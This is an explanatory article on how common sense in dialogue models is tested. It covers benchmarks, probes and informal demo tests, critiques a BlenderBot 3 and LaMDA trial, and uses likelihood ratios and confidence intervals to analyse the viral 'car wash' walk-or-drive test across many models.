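# Testing common sense in dialogue models: benchmarks, probes and the limits of demo tests

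## Common sense in conversation and three ways to test for it

In artificial intelligence research, common sense means the everyday knowledge about objects, events, people and time that speakers assume without stating, and the ability to apply it. A dialogue model (a language model that produces turns in a conversation) needs common sense because people leave so much unsaid. Researchers usually test for it in three ways. They score the model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items; they write probes, which are inputs aimed at one kind of inference; or they run a demo test, in which they chat with a public version of the model and report what it said. These methods differ greatly in how much they can show, and claims about chatbots often go further than the tests support.

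In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb replies, "I have to work." Alan understands at once that she isn't going, but to do so he has to supply the unstated fact that going to Paul's party is not work. If he had asked what she was doing today, the same reply would have meant only that she was going to work. Barb could also have cancelled the inference by adding that she might be able to leave early, so Alan's conclusion is likely rather than certain, and he has to be ready to drop it.

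People leave commonsense facts unsaid because, as the philosopher H. P. Grice observed, speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) points out that an algorithm learning from text cannot count on finding common sense written down.

Common sense has no sharp boundary. Do, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, surveyed earlier definitions and found that most papers describe it in a sentence or a paragraph and give few defining features. Two features best separated common sense from what people look up or learn in school: whether a person can pick the knowledge up from their own experience, and whether it rests only on mutual belief. On this view, it is common sense that mountains are high, but not that Washington, D.C. is the capital of the United States, however many people know it.

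### What it looks like in dialogue

Much of common sense in conversation is inferring causes and motives. For *CICERO* (Ghosal, Shen and colleagues, 2022), annotators read about 5,700 two-person dialogues and wrote down what a listener could infer from particular lines. In one, Linda has put on weight over the winter and nobody says why. The annotator supplied a cause (she didn't exercise regularly), a next event (she starts a diet) and a prerequisite (she was slimmer before the winter). In another, Jenny is moving to London and hopes to share a flat, and the annotator gave saving rent as her motive. Roughly 80% of the inferences were speculative, meaning that the dialogue did not contain the answer and the annotator had to come up with a plausible one. Such inferences are hard to test because many different answers can be plausible.

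Feelings are even harder to score, because a good reply may never mention them. Zhou, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Commonsense-Focused Dialogues for Response Generation*, give the example of someone about to perform in front of a thousand people. The listener infers that the speaker is nervous, but shows it only by choosing to reply, "Relax, you'll do great!"

Common sense in conversation includes keeping track of time. If a friend says her concert is tomorrow, a person wouldn't ask her a minute later how it went. *Commonsense Reasoning for Conversational AI* (Richardson and Heck, 2023) describes an informal trial in which Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 made this mistake.

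Some contradictions also depend on common sense. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, collected dialogues in which a speaker contradicts an earlier line. In one, a bot introduces itself as a stay-at-home mom and then, when the user asks how many kids it has, replies that it doesn't have any yet. The two lines clash because people know that a stay-at-home mom spends her day looking after her children, not because of a rule of logic.

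Finally, a tester can give the model a statement that makes no sense. If told that a fish has eaten the cat, most people would ask whether the speaker meant it the other way round. A model has to notice the problem and then act on it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a multilingual study of how models respond to users' factual errors, found that some models now push back against false statements. The pushback was often indirect or mixed with signs of agreement, and it did little to correct the misconceptions of people who read it. A tester who sorts replies into "noticed" and "missed" should therefore expect many that fit neither label.

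### Benchmarks, probes and demo tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, run the same way on every model. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In one well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is a collection of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the right one. The items are always a sample from a much larger set the makers could have used, and how they chose the sample matters. Of the 445 benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, about one in eight drew items only from datasets that were easy to obtain.

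A probe is an input written to reveal whether a model makes one particular inference. It is most useful with a control, a matching input without the feature that should change the answer. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a small model that runs on users' own devices, used both. It tested the model on 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that do not exist. The model made up an answer to 69.1% of them and declined to answer or corrected the premise on the other 34 or so. That number alone could not show whether the model had spotted the false premises or simply refused questions now and then. The audit therefore included 150 ordinary, answerable questions as controls, and the model refused only 0.7% of those, about one question. This shows that the refusals were related to the false premises, even though the model missed most of those premises.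 The questions tested factual knowledge, not common sense, but the same design can be used to test common sense.

A demo test is an informal trial in which someone chats with a system offered to the public and reports selected exchanges. Richardson and Heck ran such tests on BlenderBot 3 and a restricted demo of Google's LaMDA, and called them "preliminary observations".

| | Demo test | Probe | Benchmark |
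|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the items | The tester, often in the middle of the chat; the tester also picks which exchanges to report | The tester, beforehand, with one inference in mind | The benchmark's makers, for all later users |
| How many items | Usually a handful | From a few to several hundred | Often a thousand or more |
| Is there a control? | Rarely | Yes, if the tester writes one | Sometimes |
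| Can anyone repeat it? | Only while the same version stays online, and only roughly | Yes, with the published inputs and access to the same model | Yes, with the items, the scoring rule and access to the model |

The labels "demo test", "probe" and "benchmark" describe how someone ran a test, and the same sentence can be used in all three. If someone types the line about the fish and the cat once into a public chatbot, it is part of a demo test. If they pair it with a version in which the cat eats the fish, it becomes a probe with a control. A few hundred such pairs with a fixed scoring rule would make a small benchmark.

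### Three claims that get mixed up

Suppose a chatbot accepts the story about the fish. Someone reporting the incident could claim that the system produced X once, that it often produces X, or that the model cannot infer Y, and these claims need very different evidence.

A complete transcript, with the date and the name of the system, shows that the system said X once. To show that it often says X, a tester has to repeat the trial and count the results, including the times when nothing went wrong. Even many failures do not establish that the model lacks the ability to infer Y, because it can fail for other reasons. Forensic scientists face a similar limit. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which guides expert witnesses in England and Wales, treats "I found none of the material" as a statement of fact. "None of the material was present" is not necessarily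 a statement of fact, because the examiner's method may have missed it.

A tester may not be talking to the model alone. A deployed system combines the model with the operator's instructions, filters, tools, memory and routing (the software that decides which model handles a message), and any of these can change a reply. For example, a model may go along with a talking dog only because hidden instructions tell it to stay in a playful character. Developers and researchers can often query a model more directly through an API (application programming interface), which removes some of these layers. Results from testing the product are valid for the product, but it takes further work to show that they apply to the model.

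Another reason is that a model can have knowledge and not apply it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who was the president?", for example, is ambiguous because the answer depends on the year. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But the models nearly always answered straight away when Su and Cardie asked them the questions directly. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

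These were older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. The recognition figures also somewhat overstate the models' ability. Without reference passages, several models also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success came from a tendency to answer "ambiguous". Still, someone who had only chatted with these models would have seen almost no sign of whatever ability they had. It therefore helps to test common sense both ways, by telling the model that a fish ate the cat and by separately asking it whether a fish could eat a cat.

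### Whether a test measures what it claims to

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. It is hard to establish for common sense, partly because the definition is blurry and partly because, as Bean and colleagues note, it is hard to separate a model's reasoning from what it already knows. When Do and colleagues checked samples from two popular common sense question sets, they judged that about 27% of the items in one and 56% in the other called for some other kind of knowledge, give or take about ten points. One item, for example, was "Electrons are smaller than mesons." The language models they tried scored four to seven points lower on the items that did need common sense, so the overall score overstated the models' common sense. Only 53.4% of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review offered evidence that the benchmark measured what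 it was supposed to.

Criterion validity is how well a test score predicts performance on another task that needs the same ability. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) examined this for commonsense benchmarks by comparing 23 models. They found that the benchmarks gave consistent predictions for only a few of the eight tasks they tried. A benchmark whose individual items look sound can still lack criterion validity. This is a particular concern for dialogue because, as Zhou and colleagues noted in 2021, many benchmarks have the model choose from a list of answers, which it doesn't have in a conversation.

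### When a result is weak evidence

Calling a demo test "weak evidence" can sound like a matter of taste, but there is a way to put a number on it. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a result is under two assumptions:

likelihood ratio = probability of the result if the model lacks the ability ÷ probability of the result if the model has it

A ratio of 1 means the result does not help decide between the two. The further the ratio is above 1, the more strongly the result counts against the model.

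In the fish and cat example, a model without the relevant common sense might play along 90% of the time. A model that has it might still play along 60% of the time, because people tell jokes and stories and a friendly chatbot goes along with them. These invented figures give a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. On the scale that the Forensic Science Regulator suggests for court reports, a ratio of about 1 to 3 does not help to decide between the two propositions. A tester who thought there was a 50% chance that the model lacked the ability should raise that to 60% after seeing it play along.

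Now suppose the tester asks directly whether a fish could have eaten the cat, and says the question is serious. A model without the ability might still get it wrong 90% of the time, but a model with it would perhaps get it wrong only 5% of the time. The ratio is now 18, so a wrong answer should move the same tester from 50% to about 95% confidence that the model lacks the ability. The ratio is higher because a capable model is now less likely to fail. Most of the skill in designing a test lies in removing the reasons a capable model might fail it.

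In the first version of the test, an objection to the story would also be stronger evidence than playing along. A model with the ability has a 40% chance of objecting, compared with 10% for a model without it, so an objection is four-to-one evidence that the model has the ability.

Treating the ratio as the probability that the model lacks the ability is a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. Someone with good grounds to put that probability at only 20% beforehand would raise it to 27% after the playful version and 82% after the serious one. The probabilities that go into the ratio can be guesses too, and the Regulator requires experts who rely on experience alone to say so. A tester can easily improve one of these guesses by trying the same line on a group of people and counting how many play along.

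All of this assumes that the tester reports the result whatever it is. If someone keeps chatting until the system makes a mistake and then publishes only that mistake, the likelihood ratio of the published exchange falls towards 1, because a capable model will also make a mistake eventually.

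## Judging a demo test: BlenderBot 3 and LaMDA

Richardson and Heck's trial of BlenderBot 3 and LaMDA is fairer than that, because it includes exchanges that went well. The trial, the last part of their survey of research on common sense in dialogue, consists of eleven short exchanges, eight with BlenderBot models and three with LaMDA. In most of them, the researchers typed something that people would easily recognise as wrong and checked whether the chatbot objected, asked what they meant or carried on. They don't date the conversations, but neither system was open to the public before August 2022. Both are very old by the standards of the field, so how to draw conclusions about common sense from such exchanges now matters more than how these two systems did.

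### The BlenderBot exchanges

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the chatbot's technical report, describes three sizes of the model, with 3 billion, 30 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Richardson and Heck used the largest and what they took to be the smallest.

In a conversation with the largest model, the user mentioned performing live music the next day, and the model correctly inferred that they must be nervous. The user had also said that they had been married for five years, but the model missed the contradiction when they later said that they had met their wife last year. It then asked how the show had gone yesterday, although the show had not happened yet.

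Another user message was about a cat that had eaten the user's fish. The first reply was reasonable, although Richardson and Heck thought the model had confused which animal ate the other. They then swapped the animals, and the model replied as if a fish could eat a cat. They don't give the model's size for this pair in the text or the caption.

In four versions of a message to the 3-billion-parameter model, the user claimed to have run 0.01, 2, 10 or 1,000 miles the day before. The model's reply to 10 miles sounded more impressed than its reply to 2, which suggests some grasp of scale. But it also accepted 0.01 miles, which is about 16 metres, and 1,000 miles, which would take an average speed of more than 40 miles an hour for 24 hours.

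The same model did better with meaningless input: "Here is lace. Do you pawn me able out of that?" It replied that it wasn't sure what the user meant, and added that it did have a pawn shop. Richardson and Heck counted this as a success because the model had expressed its confusion.

### LaMDA as a tennis ball

Richardson and Heck could use LaMDA only through AI Test Kitchen, an app that Google began to roll out on 25 August 2022. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that the app was at first available to small groups of users in the United States who had asked for access. Google (2022) described its contents as experimental demos, not finished products.

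LaMDA had three demos. In "Imagine It", the user named a place and then chose among prompts, a format Gizmodo Australia compared to a choose-your-own-adventure book. In "List It", the user typed a goal and LaMDA broke it down into smaller tasks. Only "Talk About It (Dogs Edition)" let the user converse in their own words, with LaMDA playing a tennis ball that wanted to chat about dogs. ZDNet's *Google opens up its experimental AI chatbot for public testing* called this the most free-ranging of the three, but Google intended it for conversations about "dogs and only dogs".

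Google also limited the model with filters for words and phrases that broke its policies on matters such as violence, hate and personal information. It had also developed techniques to keep conversations on topic, and the dog demo was partly meant to show LaMDA sticking to dogs when a user tried to change the subject. Google called the model its latest version of LaMDA but did not give its size. The largest LaMDA model had 137 billion parameters.

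In the first of the three exchanges, the user mentioned a talking dog and LaMDA continued the conversation as if nothing were odd. In another, the user said their dog liked to paint when he felt stressed. LaMDA called this cool, said "I didn't know dogs could paint!" and said it wished it were more artistic itself. Richardson and Heck thought LaMDA had mistaken an absurd claim for a fact it hadn't come across.

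Finally, they tried the nonsense sentence about lace. The tennis ball had just asked whether the user ever wondered why dogs love having their ears scratched. It now answered its own question as though the user had asked it, saying "What a good question!" and explaining that dogs have scent glands behind their ears.

### From playing along to lacking common sense

Someone who reads these exchanges might conclude that LaMDA went along with an absurdity, so it lacks common sense. That conclusion needs several premises:

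1. The statement was absurd in the conversation where the user made it.
2. A speaker with common sense would have objected to it or asked about it.
3. The chatbot did neither because the model failed to notice the absurdity.
4. The model that failed is the one that the conclusion is about.
5. A model that fails on this statement lacks common sense more generally.

Some of the statements were much more absurd than others. Nobody can have been married for five years to someone they met last year, and nobody can run 1,000 miles in a day. But a person recovering from surgery might proudly report a run of 16 metres, and some owners get their dogs to make paintings. The user was discussing the talking dog with a talking tennis ball, so a dog that speaks fits the story Google had set up.

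Richardson and Heck assumed, without collecting replies from people, that a person would ask for clarification. That is surely right for the lace sentence. It is less clear for the marriage example, because people often let a small inconsistency pass when chatting with a stranger. For the talking dog example, it depends on whether the person thinks they are playing a game.

### Other reasons a chatbot might play along

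A chatbot can fail to make a sensible objection for reasons that have little to do with common sense. In the dog demo, the obvious possible reason is that LaMDA was staying in character as a tennis ball. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of conversations between people and chatbots, has a coding rule for this problem. It counts a chatbot as endorsing something impossible only if the chatbot appears to mean it, and leaves out jokes, hypotheticals and stories. LaMDA's acceptance of a talking dog would be hard to count under that rule.

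Designers may even want a system to play along. *Evaluating humorous response generation to playful shopping requests* describes an attempt to build shopping assistants that answer irrational requests playfully, because a humourless answer can annoy users and reduce their trust in the assistant. But the researchers' best method relied on a database of commonsense facts, and it gave better replies than the neural language models they tried. Joining in a joke well takes common sense, because the reply has to build on whatever makes the request silly. LaMDA's replies don't clearly do that. "I didn't know dogs could paint!" could be a polite response to a joke or a sincere response to a supposed fact.

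The topic limits are a good explanation for LaMDA's reply about scent glands. A technique for bringing users back to dogs might well produce an answer that ignores their last message and returns to the previous question. A BlenderBot model with 3 billion parameters replied that it was confused by the same sentence. The difference could come from a weakness in LaMDA itself or from the demo. The topic limits are a much weaker explanation for the talking dog, since "dogs can't talk" would have been on topic.

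Google may also have instructed LaMDA to be agreeable. It mentioned no such instruction, but it invited users to rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue, so "nice" was the only favourable label. BlenderBot 3's makers asked paid raters whether each reply was engaging, consistent, knowledgeable and factually correct. A chatbot that questions every odd remark may not seem nice or engaging.

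BlenderBot 3 was not asked to play a tennis ball, but Shuster and colleagues trained it partly on conversations set in a medieval fantasy world, many of them from players of a text-adventure game. These supplied about 342,000 of the roughly 1.55 million examples used to train it to write replies, or 22%. In many of these conversations, the right response to a strange event is to carry on with the story.

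BlenderBot 3's filters could also replace a reply with an unrelated one if they flagged either the user's message or the model's draft as potentially unsafe. Meta AI (2022) acknowledged that avoiding sensitive topics could make the chatbot seem off-topic. A tester who didn't know about the filters could mistake such a reply for the model's failure to follow the conversation.

The question about yesterday's show seems too closely tied to the conversation to have come from a filter. It may have come from the chatbot's memory. BlenderBot 3 wrote short summaries of what users said, stored them and sometimes used them when replying. In one example from Shuster and colleagues, the remark "it's all true, my cat is black!" might become "I have a black cat." A similar summary of the message about the show could easily have dropped the word "tomorrow". The mistake would still be BlenderBot 3's, because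 the same model wrote the summaries and the replies. But it would be a mistake in the summary, and the model might have got the days right if it had relied on the conversation itself.

Many of these explanations were easy to check while the demos were online. BlenderBot 3's demo let users click on a reply to see the search results or memories behind it, and it showed when the system had avoided an inappropriate response.

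| Possible explanation | Exchange it might explain | A check the tester could have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in character | The talking dog and the painting dog | Ask, "Seriously, can real dogs do that?" |
| Topic limits | LaMDA's reply to the lace sentence | Use a nonsense sentence about dogs, so that there is no other topic to leave |
| A safety filter | Any BlenderBot 3 reply that suddenly changes the subject | Look at the demo's explanation of the reply |
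| A faulty memory | The question about yesterday's show | Look at what the chatbot had stored about the show |

Asking LaMDA a serious question during the dog demo might not have tested its knowledge, because the instructions that kept it in character could have shaped that answer too. But if LaMDA had answered that real dogs can't paint, that would have been good evidence that it had the knowledge and was playing a role.

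### Which model answered

Another problem is that the results for the runs and BlenderBot's reply to the lace sentence may not have come from BlenderBot 3. Richardson and Heck attributed both to the 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3, but their footnote links to blenderbot-3B on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The "3B" in that name refers to the model's size, and the model's file history on the site goes back to about 2020, two years before BlenderBot 3 came out.

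The file appears to be the first BlenderBot, which came in a 2.7-billion-parameter version, according to ParlAI, Meta's software project for dialogue research. The small version of BlenderBot 3 was available elsewhere, in the collection of models described on ParlAI's *BlenderBot 3* page. The footnote could contain the wrong link, but if the link is right, five of the eight BlenderBot exchanges came from an older model than the one Richardson and Heck named.

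Paid raters who chatted with both models judged 46.3% of the small BlenderBot 3's replies to be knowledgeable, against 14.7% for the first BlenderBot. Shuster and colleagues noted that the older model tended to make engaging remarks and mention few facts. One would therefore expect the older model to respond enthusiastically to a 1,000-mile run.

Even with the right file, the small BlenderBot 3 would be a poor substitute for the large one. Meta built them on different language models, and they generated replies in different ways. Under Meta's settings, the small one had to write at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each reply, so it couldn't give a short answer such as "What?" If the model Richardson and Heck used had a similar minimum, this might explain why it went on to mention a pawn shop after saying it didn't understand.

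However, the difference in overall quality was modest. Raters gave the small BlenderBot 3 an average of 4.27 and judged 80.6% of its replies consistent, compared with 4.45 and 85.8% for the large one. A tester who has tried only the small model can reasonably guess how good the large one is, but should report this as a guess.

### What the talking dog is worth

The likelihood ratio shows how much the tennis ball weakens the evidence. The percentages that follow are invented for illustration.

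Suppose that a model without the relevant common sense would go along with the talking dog 95% of the time. A model that has it might stay in character 60% of the time and go along for that reason. In the other 40% of cases it would step outside the story, but half the time it would take the remark as a joke and go along anyway. Altogether, the capable model goes along with probability

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

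and the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.2. Someone who started with a 50% belief that LaMDA lacked the ability should end up at 54%.

The next table shows what would happen if the tester could remove the character and then also make clear that the remark was serious.

| Setting | Chance that a capable model goes along | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the model lacks the ability, starting from 50% |
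|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball, tone unclear | 80% | 1.2 | 54% |
| No character, tone unclear | 50% | 1.9 | 66% |
| No character, clearly serious | 5% | 19 | 95% |

Removing the tennis ball persona is not enough by itself, because the likelihood ratio would still be below 3, too low to help on the Forensic Science Regulator's scale. Telling the persona about more talking dogs would not help much either, because whatever made a capable model play along the first time would still affect its replies.

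The question about yesterday's show is better evidence, though it also comes from a single conversation. The chatbot made a mistake of its own instead of just letting one pass, and neither politeness nor storytelling explains why it would move a concert from tomorrow to yesterday. A model that can't keep track of days might make this mistake in 30% of such conversations, and a model that can might make it in 5%, because of a bad memory summary or some other slip. That ratio of 6 would raise a 50% belief that the model can't keep track of days to 86%. The ratio is higher than for the talking dog because a capable model would rarely make this mistake, even though the weaker model wouldn't make it most of the time either.

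Separate evidence also suggests that BlenderBot 3 had trouble with consistency. Shuster and colleagues collected 100 conversations with each model, and raters judged about one in seven of the large model's replies inconsistent, an average of roughly one per eight-reply conversation. These ratings cover all kinds of inconsistency, but they make it much more likely that Richardson and Heck had found a common fault rather than a rare one.

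### What Richardson and Heck claimed

Richardson and Heck wrote that their preliminary observations were not a thorough evaluation. They credited the models with sometimes asking for clarification or expressing confusion without explicit training to do so. They used the observations to argue for more research, in a survey that also reviewed the available benchmarks. A few examples are enough for that purpose, because they show that chatbots sometimes mishandle absurd statements.

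The inputs are also less artificial than they look. Shuster and colleagues had raters examine messages that members of the public typed to BlenderBot 3. The raters judged 31% of the messages to be bad, and about a fifth of those to be nonsensical or incorrect. That is around one message in fifteen, so a public chatbot needs some way of dealing with nonsense.

In places, though, Richardson and Heck's wording goes further than their evidence. In the caption to the conversation about the marriage and the show, they write that violations of common sense "often go undetected by dialogue models", but a single conversation can't show how often this happens. Their abstract refers to the "limited commonsense capabilities" of the two systems, which is a claim about ability. They don't say how many conversations they had or how they chose which ones to print, so a reader can't work out a failure rate.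 The paper supports the narrower claim that LaMDA, while playing a tennis ball in a restricted Google demo, once accepted a user's talking dog without comment.

Failing on one statement is even weaker evidence that a model lacks common sense in general. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on the model, includes an example with questions about what people believe, such as where someone will look for an object that another person has moved. LaMDA got such a question wrong without help but answered a similar one correctly after seeing one worked example, so its first answer did not show that it was incapable of the inference.

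### The samples that BlenderBot 3's makers published

The makers of a chatbot can select examples too, and they have more reason than outsiders to choose flattering ones. Shuster and colleagues were open about selecting theirs. They printed 13 of their own conversations with the largest BlenderBot 3 under the heading "Cherry-picked and Lemon-picked Examples". Lemon-picked examples are ones chosen to show the model's failures.

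Six of the conversations went well, on subjects such as yoga, pet hamsters and the history of the world. In the other seven, the chatbot made mistakes such as avoiding a question about which games were available on a virtual reality headset, claiming to have taste buds, and having an unsafe conversation about kidney transplants that got past its safety filters. It also failed to understand a source it had found, which said that the Thunderbolt roller coaster operated until 1982 and stood unused until its demolition in 2000.

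Printing bad conversations ("lemons") as well as good ones ("cherries") shows readers more of the range of a chatbot's behaviour. But the authors picked both kinds, so the near-even split between them doesn't show how often BlenderBot 3 went wrong.

In one of the six successes, an author asked BlenderBot 3 to play a chipmunk, and it did. If the author had then mentioned a talking dog, objecting that dogs can't talk would have made BlenderBot 3 a worse conversational partner. The same reply can be a success or a failure depending on what the user has asked for, so a demo test needs to record the user's instructions along with the reply.

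Meta also publicly released BlenderBot 3's code and smaller models, and offered the largest model to researchers on request. Others could therefore rerun Richardson and Heck's inputs under known settings. Google had not released LaMDA, so people outside the company couldn't repeat the talking dog test without the tennis ball.

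## How much a handful of conversations can show

Anyone could repeat the best-known demo test of 2026. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, trace it to a 15 February post on the social network Mastodon. A user called Kévin had typed "I want to wash my car" into ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity, followed by "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" All four told him to walk. He should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a technology forum, according to Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*.

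The post's evidence was one answer from each of four products. In *About the AI Roundtable*, Wunderlich recalls that people were sharing screenshots of single answers, that their saved memories and settings might have affected the replies, and that people who ran the same test were getting different results. He decided to run the test more carefully for Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one API.

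### Opper's test of 53 models

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put Kévin's question to each model with no system prompt (instructions an operator places before the conversation). Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and explain why. On a single run, 11 chose drive and 42 chose walk. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times, and only five answered correctly every time.

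| Correct answers in ten runs | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
| 8 | 2 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 7 | 1 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, all Llama and Mistral models |

One run per model was enough to estimate how the whole group would do, but it was a poor guide to any single model. The models answered correctly in 11 of 53 first runs (21%) and 106 of 530 repeat runs (20%), although Wunderlich wrote that the results "got worse" with ten runs. Perplexity's Sonar and Kimi K2.5 both answered correctly the first time, but Sonar then got none of its ten repeat runs right and Kimi got five. GLM-4.7 failed the first time and then got six out of ten.

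Opper also had Rapidata, a company that collects answers from people online, ask 10,000 people the question with the same two options. 71.5% of the people said drive.

### What ten runs can rule out

If a model answers correctly with probability p each time, the chance that it gets ten runs in a row wrong is (1 − p)^10, which is about 5% when p is 26%. A tester who sees ten wrong answers in ten runs, and rules out any p that would make this result less than 5% likely, can conclude only that the model's true rate of correct answers is below about 26%. Statisticians call this a one-sided 95% bound.

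| Runs, all of them wrong | Highest true rate of correct answers still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |

Kévin's post belongs in the first row because it had one answer from each chatbot. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question 20 times, with the car wash 100 metres away, and it never recommended driving. That narrows the plausible range for how often it would recommend driving to between 0% and 14%.

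Ten runs can't establish Wunderlich's claim that the right answer "isn't accessible to" the 33 models that never gave it. A model that answers correctly 10% of the time has a 35% chance of being wrong ten times in a row, so a few of the 33 may well be such models. Sonar, one of the 33, had answered correctly in an earlier run.

By the same arithmetic, a model that scores ten out of ten might still fail up to about a quarter of the time, so that score doesn't establish Wunderlich's claim that the five models with it were the only reliable ones.

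For scores in between, a common choice is the Wilson interval, which gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well:

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here s is the share of correct answers, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. GPT-5 got seven out of ten, which gives (0.892 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 40% to 89%. Its true rate could have been 30 points below the human figure of 71.5% or well above it, though Wunderlich wrote that GPT-5 had done "about as reliably as the average human" because its score was close to that figure. He would have needed about 310 runs to measure the rate to within five points. Ten runs are also too few to distinguish GPT-5 from the two models that scored eight.

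All of these figures assume that the runs are independent. If a system always returns the same text, a hundred runs give the tester no more information than one. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks found that four GPT models in ChatGPT gave the same wrong answer, word for word, when extended thinking was off. The blogger declined to count this as four separate failures.

Each of the 89 runs in that collection, 34 of which failed, consisted of asking the question once in a fresh chat and scoring the first reply. *The Carwash Test*, the page that explains the method, argues that the test should work this way because most software built on a model uses its first response. That is a good reason to score first replies, but finding out how often they are right takes many of them. With one run per date, it is easy to mistake luck for a change in the model. DeepSeek R1 failed in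 April and passed in May, and chorrocks concluded that DeepSeek had updated it. But a model that gets the question right half the time would fail and then pass in a quarter of such pairs without any update.

### Objections to the wording

Many people blamed the question, which leaves out where the car is and whether the owner means to wash it at the car wash. The owner might be collecting a car already there, or buying soap to use at home. A subtler objection follows from Grice's account of conversation. People rarely ask questions with obvious answers, so a cooperative listener may assume the speaker has some reason to consider walking.

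The models' explanations suggest that most of them weren't assuming the car was already at the car wash. Wunderlich found that the wrong answers gave much the same reasons: the distance was short, and walking would save fuel and be better for the environment. Claude Opus 4.5 was a possible exception, because it suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through, which makes sense if the car is already there. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but Jo tested the assumption more directly. When told that the car was parked in the driveway at home, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended driving in only 6 of 20 trials.

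Opper's format made models choose between "walk" and "drive", so they could not ask where the car was, which would have been a sensible response. How much this matters depends on whether users want a chatbot to ask such questions. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the IBM scientist Chris Hay says a model that kept asking them "would get annoying really quickly".

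### Objections to the human baseline

With 10,000 answers, the sampling error on the 71.5% is less than one percentage point either way, but it is much less clear what the figure measures. Rapidata puts short surveys inside mobile apps, where people can answer one instead of watching an advertisement, and they gain nothing by answering correctly. Some of them probably pressed a button without reading the question. If 57% of respondents had chosen at random and everyone else had said drive, the result would also have been 71.5%. At the other extreme, every respondent may have read the question carefully and 28.5% may have thought that walking was right. These cases give the same result, so a larger sample wouldn't help to distinguish them.

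The models also had to write out their reasoning, while Wunderlich describes the people as having "two buttons and no time to think". The human figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how people do when they answer quickly, but a poor one of what they would do if they actually had a dirty car and a car wash down the road.

Another problem is that the survey asked many people once each, whereas Opper asked each model ten times. The 71.5% is a share of people. Perhaps about seven in ten people would always say drive and the rest would always say walk. GPT-5's seven out of ten describes how much one model's answers vary, so the two numbers would measure different things even if they matched exactly.

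Human baselines in AI research are often weak. Wei et al. reviewed 113 of them in *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* and found shortcomings in how researchers had collected and reported them.

### Why more runs of one question don't help much

If Wunderlich had asked GPT-5 the question a thousand times, he would know almost exactly how often it answers "drive" to that wording. He would still know little about its common sense, because a model that gets this fact wrong may get most others right.

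A test score varies for at least three reasons: which questions the tester picks (the items), how the tester words them, and chance differences between runs. If the tester draws the questions at random from some larger set, the typical error in the estimate of the model's overall success rate is

√(a²/Q + b²/(Q × W) + c²/(Q × W × R))

where Q is the number of questions, W the number of wordings of each question, and R the number of runs of each wording. The letters a, b and c stand for how much success rates vary between questions, between wordings and between runs. More runs shrink only the last term. With invented but plausible values of 30, 15 and 31 percentage points, the errors are as follows.

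| What the tester does | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One question, one run | 46 points |
| One question, 10 runs | 35 points |
| One question, 100 runs | 34 points |
| One question in 10 wordings, 10 runs of each | 31 points |
| 100 different questions, one run of each | 5 points |

Each of the last three rows uses 100 answers. Running one question more than ten times adds almost nothing to a measure of general ability, but it's the right way to find out whether the model is reliable on that question.

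Car-wash results can depend heavily on how the test is set up. GPT-OSS-120B answered "drive" in only one of Opper's ten runs, but preferred driving on all six wordings that Li and colleagues tried. Wording may not fully explain the difference, because Li and colleagues also placed the car wash 100 metres away and measured the model's preference from its probabilities instead of its written answers. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0 to 20 correct answers out of 20 when only the instructions around the question changed.

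Newer models mostly get the original question right. In Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, a poll from July 2026, all four models (Grok 4.5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash) said drive. Slightly older models were less consistent. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash said walk in one Opper poll and drive in another. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, GPT-5.2 said drive, although it had got none out of ten right in February, and GLM-5 said walk, although it had got eight right. Each poll result is a single answer, so it is weak evidence about any one model.

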